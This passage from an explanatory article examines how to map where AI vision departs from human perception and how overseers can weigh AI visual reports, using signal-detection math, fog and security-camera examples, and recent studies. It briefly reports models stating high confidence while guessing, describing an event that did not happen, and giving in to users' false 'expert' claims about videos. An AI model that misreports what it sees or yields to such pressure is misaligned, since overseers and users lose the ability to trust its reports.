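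The average is about 50% by design, because every human answer agrees with exactly one classifier of the pair. None of the four classifiers did clearly better than the others. In a simulation where people's answers followed one classifier's judgments, that classifier reached about 86% to 88%.

Seventeen other robust classifiers, which had no role in making the images, give a better idea of the general gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two people. Classifiers that were more robust to adversarial attacks weren't reliably closer to people. The 67.3% figure doesn't estimate agreement on everyday photographs, because the search selected images that mislead similar classifiers. Both search methods are more useful for finding dimensions to add to a map than for estimating how often a model fails.

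### From artificial stimuli to natural ones

A map built from dots and stripes is useful to most people only if it also predicts errors on ordinary pictures and video. In tests by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, contrast sensitivity predicted which frequencies two models needed most to classify photographs. The more sensitive model also lost more accuracy when noise or filtering affected those frequencies. High sensitivity can therefore mark a weakness, because a model may depend on the details it detects best. But the photographs came from only ten easy categories, and the researchers had altered them in a known way, so the result doesn't show that contrast sensitivity can predict which unaltered photograph a model will misread.

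In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) compared 14 people with 76 networks. They added noise to gray, low-contrast photographs in one frequency band at a time and found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. These thresholds reveal the range of frequencies an observer relies on, called the observer's channel. The human channel was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Earlier experiments had found a similar width for letters and stripes, which suggests that for people this measurement carries over from simple patterns to photographs.

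The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, so noise that hardly affects people can still disrupt a network. The channel's width, center and peak sensitivity together explained 51% of the variation in shape bias across networks. They predicted adversarial robustness well only among networks trained for it, where they explained 66% of the variation. That group was about ten versions of one network, and three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the variation among ten networks by chance.

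Prediction also clearly fails in some cases. In experiments by Tangemann and colleagues, the motion energy model did better than the optical flow networks on random dots, but more than half of the networks did better than it on ordinary video.

Models can also answer questions about natural images without using much of the visual detail. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three small open models answered questions from twelve benchmarks as the images became more blurred. Between 28.7% and 48.1% of their answers stayed the same at every level of blur, even when the outlines of objects were indistinguishable. Some of these answers probably matched by chance, since many visual questions have only a few options. A blur threshold can't predict errors on questions whose answers don't change with blur.

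*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real scenes. Observers look at a picture, read that an object will move a certain distance, and answer a question about the scene after the move, such as which object will then be closest to the one that moved.

| | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real tabletops | 77.2% | 89.9% |
| Simulated rooms | 64.2% | 60.2% |

GPT-6 Astra's results on the simulated rooms suggested it would do about as well as people on real scenes or slightly worse, but it did much better. The two sets differ in more than realism, though. The simulated scenes are whole rooms, the questions are partly different, and many depend on small differences in distance. The human score on the simulated rooms also comes from only 120 answers, with a 95% interval of 55% to 72%, so the model may not be behind people there.

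When Liu and colleagues trained three open models on simulated scenes alone, accuracy on real scenes rose by at least 16.9 percentage points. Training on simulated scenes can therefore improve a model's accuracy on real ones, even if its score on simulated scenes is a poor predictor of its score on real ones.

None of these studies ran the most direct test of a map. To run it, an experimenter would estimate the contrast, object size and motion in several thousand ordinary images or clips, use the map to predict which ones a model will get wrong, and check whether those predictions are better than predictions based only on the model's average accuracy. Current evidence better supports the more modest use of predicting how a known degradation will change average accuracy. Leube and colleagues did something similar for human vision through blurred lenses.

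### Profiles by ability

Most recent tests of multimodal models sort questions by ability, such as counting or reading text, instead of by stimulus level. In *FlowBench*, which sorts questions this way, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than people on questions about whether objects are within a certain distance of each other (85.6% correct versus 71.3%). People often answered as if nothing had moved. They were right on 84% of the questions whose answer stayed the same after the move, but on only 68.5% of those whose answer changed. The people were twelve volunteers from the researchers' own lab, and they answered a different selection of questions from the model.

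Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, tested eight models on 2,876 questions covering 21 abilities. A model got credit if at least one of three attempts was right. The two best models had similar totals but different profiles:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Recognizing patterns in grids | 92.6% | 63.0% |
| Tracing lines | 84.0% | 80.0% |
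| Recognizing characters | 53.9% | 66.9% |
| Counting | 27.5% | 22.9% |

Counting was the weakest ability on average, and no model scored above 27.5%. These scores exaggerate the gap between models and people because Su and colleagues kept only questions that three annotators had all answered correctly and removed those that were too easy for models. The annotators could also zoom in, whereas Qwen received resized images.

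*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently models succeed across related questions and repeated attempts. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions, and 58% of the prompts include an image. Across 18 models, the estimated chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts at each question in a family was 98.5% to 100%, but the estimated chance of succeeding in all 16 attempts ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

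The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and completed 92.4% of the families without a mistake. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have completed only about 70% of them without a mistake (0.978¹⁶), so its errors must be concentrated on a few prompts that it fails repeatedly.

Yet failing one prompt barely predicted failing the others in its family. Among the top 12 models, the chance of completing a family was only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than if failures on the four prompts were unrelated. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, while the other three prompts caused few errors. The label "spatial reasoning" doesn't capture what makes that prompt hard. Prompts like this could suggest new axes for a map. One candidate is how much of an object is hidden, since overlapping or partly hidden objects contributed to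 16% of the failures.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A model assigned these causes, and a second model attributed nearly the same share to perception. Models tended to do worse on the kinds of question where people did better, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between their accuracies across 19 kinds. Part of this reversal may come from how the questions were selected, because each had to make at least one model fail.

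An ability label can cover very different stimuli. One counting question in *Humanity's First Exam* asks how many mugs have no steam rising from them (4), while one in *HumanSightBench* asks how many rings have exactly the same color as a marked one (106). A low counting score therefore doesn't show whether a model can count six people in a doorway. An experimenter could find out by varying the number, size and overlap of the people until accuracy falls. Thresholds give the exact conditions under which accuracy falls, but they don't show which tasks to test. It therefore makes sense to use an ability profile to find a weak spot and then map that ability in detail.

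### How quickly a map goes out of date

A map can change considerably from one version of a model to the next. In the vision families of *Humanity's First Exam*, the chance of 16 successes rose from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their prompts in late July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models in their November results came out after that. They had used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select prompts, but by the main test it was no longer available and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A user could therefore keep requesting the same model by name and get answers that the old map doesn't apply to.

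Settings matter too. When GPT-6.2 Astra ran at low reasoning effort, its chance of completing a family fell from 92.4% to 74.3%.

Human thresholds stay valid much longer than the model's, which helps because they cost more to measure. After the model is updated, an experimenter can keep the human thresholds and retest the model in a sample of cells, using stimuli at its old thresholds, where its accuracy used to be 75%. If the old and new tests each use 200 new images per cell, a change of about 9 percentage points in a cell is larger than chance usually produces. If several of the sampled cells have changed, all the model's thresholds need to be measured again.

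## Which visual reports should overseers trust?

A map shows how often a model detects an event under given conditions and how often it raises a false alarm. An overseer who receives a report from the model needs to know how likely the report is to be true, which also depends on how common the event is.

### What an alarm or a silence is worth

Suppose a model watches 10,000 clips from a security camera, and 100 of them (1%) show someone climbing a fence. If H is the model's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a clip contains a climber:

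odds after an alarm = odds before × H/F

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − H)/(1 − F)

The odds before any report are 1 to 99. The table shows the results for four invented cases.

| | Climbers caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Silent clips with a climber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 2, neutral cut-off | 84 | 1,584 | 5% | 0.19% |
| d' = 2, strict cut-off | 14 | 10 | 58% | 0.86% |
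| d' = 4, fairly strict cut-off | 95 | 99 | 49% | 0.05% |
| d' = 0 | 16 | 1,584 | 1% | 1% |

The first model has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, but only 5% of its alarms are right, because there are 99 times as many clips without a climber as with one. With the same sensitivity (d') and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 58% of alarms are right, but the model catches only 14% of climbers, and the absence of an alarm barely lowers the chance that a clip contains one. Moving the cut-off to make alarms more reliable makes the absence of an alarm less reliable, and vice versa, so both improve only if d' increases.

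The last model can't distinguish clips with a climber from clips without one, so the chance of a climber is 1% whether or not it reports one. The lack of a report is therefore no evidence that there was no climber. A model that never reported a climber would be equally uninformative, even though it would be right about 99% of the clips.

People often overlook this effect of rare events. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) give the standard example, breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and mammograms detect 80% of cancers but wrongly flag 10% of healthy women, only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer. Physicians asked for this figure often give the 80% hit rate instead.

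### Accept, check or disregard

What to do with a report depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the probability of an event after the report. An unnecessary response costs R, a missed event costs M, and a check that reveals the truth costs K. The overseer has three options, with these expected costs:

- Respond: (1 − p) × R
- Do nothing: p × M
- Check: K

The overseer should accept an alarm if responding has the lowest expected loss, accept silence if doing nothing has the lowest expected loss, and otherwise ask for a second source. If H and F are about equal under the current conditions, the report barely changes p, so the overseer should decide as if there were no model.

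Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a check, 20 to an unnecessary response and 400 to a missed climber. After an alarm from the first model in the table, the expected loss is 19 for responding and 20 for doing nothing, so the overseer should check. After silence from that model, the expected loss from doing nothing is only 0.8, so the overseer can accept the silence. After silence from the strict model, it is 3.4, so the overseer should check. The overseer could safely skip the check after an alarm only if the alarm were more than 95% likely to be right.

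The costs also determine the best cut-off. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula while discussing how people check AI-assisted work for errors. Applied to events, it sets the cut-off where the evidence is β times as likely with an event as without one:

β = (probability of no event / probability of an event) × (extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a miss)

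If the overseer checks every alarm, a false alarm is worse than a correct silence by 1, and a miss is worse than a hit by 399. β is therefore 99 × 1/399, or about 0.25. In the equal-variance model, c equals ln(β)/d', which is −0.70 when d' is 2. The vision model then catches 96% of climbers and has a false-alarm rate of 38%.

Only 2.5% of its alarms are right, but using the lenient cut-off and checking each alarm by hand is still the least burdensome option. Checking all 10,000 clips would take 10,000 checks. Checking only the alarms, with missed climbers counted in the total, is equivalent to about 8,100 checks with a neutral cut-off and about 5,700 with the lenient one. If every alarm instead triggered a full response without a check, β would be about 5, and the best cut-off would catch only 58% of climbers.

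The hit rate H and false-alarm rate F should come from the part of the map that matches the camera, lighting and target size. If nobody has tested those conditions, the overseer should treat the lack of a report as uninformative until someone does.

### A driving case: fog

Fog is a good test case because physics links its density to contrast. An object at distance z in fog with visibility V retains a fraction exp(−3.912z/V) of its contrast, which is 2% at the limit of visibility (z = V).

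Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, starts braking one second after its camera captures a pedestrian, and slows by 7 meters per second every second. It needs about 28 meters to stop. If the system samples one frame per second, the pedestrian may go unseen for almost another second, so the system has to detect them from about 42 meters away. In fog with a visibility of 50 meters, less than 4% of the pedestrian's contrast remains at 42 meters.

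A useful threshold would therefore have to show that the system detects a figure of that size in pixels at less than 4% of its normal contrast. The usual standard of 75% correct would be far too low, so the tester would need to find the contrast at which the system detects nearly every pedestrian. The tester would also need the false-alarm rate, since unnecessary braking is dangerous too. The lapse rate matters most at that end of the psychometric function, because a system that misses 2% of clearly visible pedestrians can't reach 99% at any contrast.

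Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured how fog affects five small open models, though not in a driving system. They added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked the models which of four objects was inside a red box. Accuracy stayed close to normal at a visibility of 62.5 meters, then fell to about chance between 15.6 and 3.9 meters. The distances depend on software estimates of depth in each photograph, so they could all be too long or too short by the same factor.

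A standard set of fog distortions, with five levels of severity, would not have revealed this failure. Fauzan and Surya estimate that those levels correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 meters. The distortions hardly affected accuracy, so a tester who relied on them might have concluded that fog was harmless.

The yes/no version shows that a model's failure to report an object can be misleading. When visibility was about 2 meters, three of the models said "yes" to at most 1% of correct names for the object in the box and at most 1% of wrong names, so their d' was about zero. Their average confidence in these answers, based on the probabilities they assigned to "yes" and "no", was 92% to 100%. If an overseer asked such a model whether the object ahead was a person, it would almost always answer "no" with high confidence, whether or not the object was a person.

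### Does confidence follow what a model can see?

In the four-option task, four of Fauzan and Surya's five models stated an average confidence of 61% to 100% in the thickest fog, where they were guessing. The fifth gave no usable ratings. An overseer couldn't have told from these ratings that the models couldn't see, which is a reason to rely more on a map of where machine vision departs from human perception.

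Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found the same problem with photographs of food. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was between 87% and 90% under all 19 conditions. In severe low light, its average stated confidence was still 87%, although its accuracy was 22%.

The probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer were more informative than its stated confidence. Under strong glare, a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 91% of the time, compared with 69% for stated confidence. Some of the higher scores rest on very little evidence, since the model got only one of the 100 undistorted pictures wrong. In severe low light, neither measure was reliable. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the picture reaches the model.

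Larger models are also poor at predicting their weaknesses. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* compared 27 open and six proprietary models' predictions of their accuracy on different kinds of visual task with their actual scores. The open models predicted 84% on average and scored 72%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 18 points higher than it predicted. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% on average and scored 87%, but it predicted its lowest score for finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%.

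When the researchers compared two kinds of task, the open models correctly predicted which was harder only 52% of the time. Judging by other models' average accuracy gave the right answer 94% of the time. An overseer who wants to know where a model is likely to fail should therefore check how similar models have performed before asking the model itself.

Training can change the confidence a model reports without making that confidence depend on what the model sees. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a method that trains models to rate their confidence in perception and reasoning separately. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tests whether those ratings depend on the model's preceding analysis of the image. When researchers varied parts of that analysis, the visual confidence rating hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases before the training and 70% to 79% after it.

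A model that is well calibrated on text may not be well calibrated on images. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two of 15 models rated their confidence on 200 text questions better than a human tester did, but there was only one tester and the questions didn't require vision.

Letting a model decline to answer works better, at least in some tasks. Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At a visibility of 7.8 meters, four models chose it for 85% to 97% of the four-option questions. When the option was worded "I don't know" instead, one of them chose it only 53% of the time. On the yes/no questions, the same four models declined at most 10% of the time. The fifth model declined 96% of the four-option questions even when the pictures were clear. An overseer should test this option on both clear and unreadable images before relying on it.

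Without such testing, models may almost never use an "unsure" option. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people judging whether legal evidence was AI-generated answered "unsure" 5.4% of the time, while multimodal models did so in nine of 5,600 responses (0.16%).

### Do people rely on the right reports?

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection task in which the person has to detect the system's mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to ten data sets with over 41,000 human decisions. Half of the data sets were visual, covering skin cancer, colonoscopy and deepfake videos. The AI advice came from specialized systems, not multimodal models.

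When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, and they adopted incorrect advice 20% of the time. If the first figure is the hit rate and the second is the false-alarm rate, these pooled rates give a d' of 0.43, meaning people could barely tell good advice from bad, and a c of +0.63, meaning they usually kept their own answer.

Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person settles the cases where they disagree. The second procedure was more accurate in all ten data sets, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, agreed with it 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a d' of 0.48, almost the same as before, but a c of −0.31.

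Most of the improvement on disputed cases seems to come from siding with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right in about 62% of those cases. The procedure would work less well with a model that was usually wrong when it disagreed with people. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. Explaining the AI's advice didn't consistently make people better at telling good advice from bad.

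People also expect a model that does well at one task to do well at others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that when people's estimate of an AI's ability on one task was 10 points higher, their initial estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, even when the tasks were unrelated. With vision, this can be a serious mistake, since a model may describe a room well but misread a label in it.

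This happened in a study of blind and low-vision people who used an app based on GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) collected 551 diary entries from 20 participants over two weeks for *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. The app's initial descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, and participants rated its trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5. But 22.2% of its answers to their follow-up questions were wrong. Of its answers about text and graphics, 34.6% contained errors, including wrong medication doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

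An app's average accuracy at reading text is a poor guide to whether someone can trust it with a medicine label. A useful threshold would be the smallest or blurriest print at which it can tell 100 mg from 200 mg. Testers should use photographs taken by blind people and include both doses equally often, so that the app can't succeed by guessing the usual one. The photographs should include curved bottles. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which two older reading tools recognized every word in printed material such as magazines but only 13% of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

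Even above that threshold, a wrong dose may be so harmful that the user, who can't check by looking, should ask a second source, such as a pharmacist or a sighted person.

### Does a second model help?

A second model is cheaper than a second person, but it helps only if it doesn't miss the same things. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) gave three small proprietary models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over 17,000 questions about photographs. They counted a question as an error only if a model got it wrong three times in a row. In each pair of models, both missed 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one missed. If the two models made the same number of errors, each missed about half of the questions the other missed.

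When two models missed the same question, another model attributed both errors to the same cause 71% to 76% of the time. Part of this agreement is due to chance, because some causes were much more common than others. Hou and colleagues also trained a small network to predict which questions a model would miss, using only the question and image. It assigned a higher risk to a missed question than to other questions about 80% of the time. An overseer could use such a predictor to decide which reports to check.

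In the security camera example, a second model helps less if it shares the first model's errors. Suppose each model catches 84 of the 100 climbers, and the overseer checks a clip if either raises an alarm. If their errors are unrelated, both models miss about three climbers, and the total cost of checks and misses falls from 8,100 to about 4,000. If they share half of their misses and false alarms, both miss eight climbers and the total cost is about 5,700. The overseer could have made that smaller saving without a second model, by lowering the first model's cut-off.

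Adding more models brings diminishing returns. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 vision-language models from eight families were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right. Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models.

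But models don't share every weakness. The failures that Kang and colleagues found on easy questions were mostly specific to one or a few models, so a second model should catch many of them. In *MarrBench* (2026), four leading models looked for defects on a circuit board. Gemini 4 Argon and Qwen3.8-Max marked both defects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol missed a thin trace. An overseer using either of the models that missed it would have needed to choose Gemini or Qwen as the second model to catch the error.

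Comparing models can also help people who can't see the picture. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people. When participants were told where nine descriptions from three models agreed or differed, they identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with a single description. They also trusted the descriptions less overall, so part of the gain may come from being more willing to doubt any claim. Comparing descriptions can't reveal an error that all the models make.

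When models share a weakness, a different kind of system is a better second source than another model. Every multimodal model tested on SpookyBench scored zero, so adding another would not have helped, but a motion energy filter might detect the movement. Similarly, radar could detect what a camera misses in fog. Specialist networks can also be far better than general models. On a *MarrBench* task with retinal images, one specialist network scored 97.5, while the best general agent scored 18.8.

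### Objections to relying on thresholds

Thresholds from artificial displays may not apply to real scenes, as the optical flow networks showed. A model that can't find a shape in moving noise may still detect a climber, because the climber is visible in every frame. The overseer should disregard the model's failure to report an event only when the event is visible through motion alone.

Artificial tests can still predict some real failures. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measured how much misleading words pasted onto images changed the answers of 30 models. The models most affected also tended to give more false "yes" answers when real objects carried handwritten stickers. A similar measure of reliance on context predicted which models would report absent objects in unedited photographs, but five of six alternative measures predicted this better. Artificial displays are therefore most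 useful for finding conditions that might cause failures. The hit and false-alarm rates for the accept, check or disregard rule should come from recordings made with the actual camera.

Another objection is that a threshold doesn't distinguish a model that can't detect an event from one that has the information but reports something else, as LLaVA-Video does with direction. A false report may depend on the question's wording, so a good result with a neutral question may not hold with a leading one.

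*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* measures how often models reject a user's false statements about a video when the user claims to be an expert. People rejected 89.6% of the statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.9%, and the open models 42% or less. Further training to follow instructions lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's rejection rate from 37.8% to 29.1%. These models are no longer the newest, but the test shows why an overseer shouldn't suggest an answer in the question.

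A threshold limits how reliable a report can be, but it can't guarantee honesty. If the camera or software discards the evidence, rewording the question won't recover it. If the evidence reaches the model, testers can test the model's honesty with leading questions and staged events hidden in the normal video feed, but they can't rule out a false report in a situation they never tried.

Averages can also hide rare failures, which may be the ones an overseer cares about most. Moezzi, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a generated video of a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that pass an impact from one end to the other. The last ball wrongly stayed still, but the model described it swinging out as usual. A model that fills in what normally happens will do well on ordinary clips but fail on unusual ones. The best model's few errors in *Humanity's First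 Exam* were also concentrated on prompts that it failed repeatedly.

Some misses also matter more than others. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people explaining their ratings of a detection system mentioned whether a person was on the tracks and how far away the train was. A hit rate that counts everyone in view equally could be high even if the system missed people lying on the rails. Testers should therefore measure the most dangerous cases separately and retest any that the model has failed before.

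Ruling out rare failures requires large tests. If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate is about 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than one event in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 events without a miss.

An overseer can check more directly whether the model's silence can be trusted by auditing a random sample of the clips in which it reported nothing. At the costs in the fence example, the silence is worth accepting if fewer than one in 400 of these clips contains a climber. Finding no climbers in a random sample of 1,200 of them would be enough to show this, provided that the camera, the model and the frequency of climbers stay the same.
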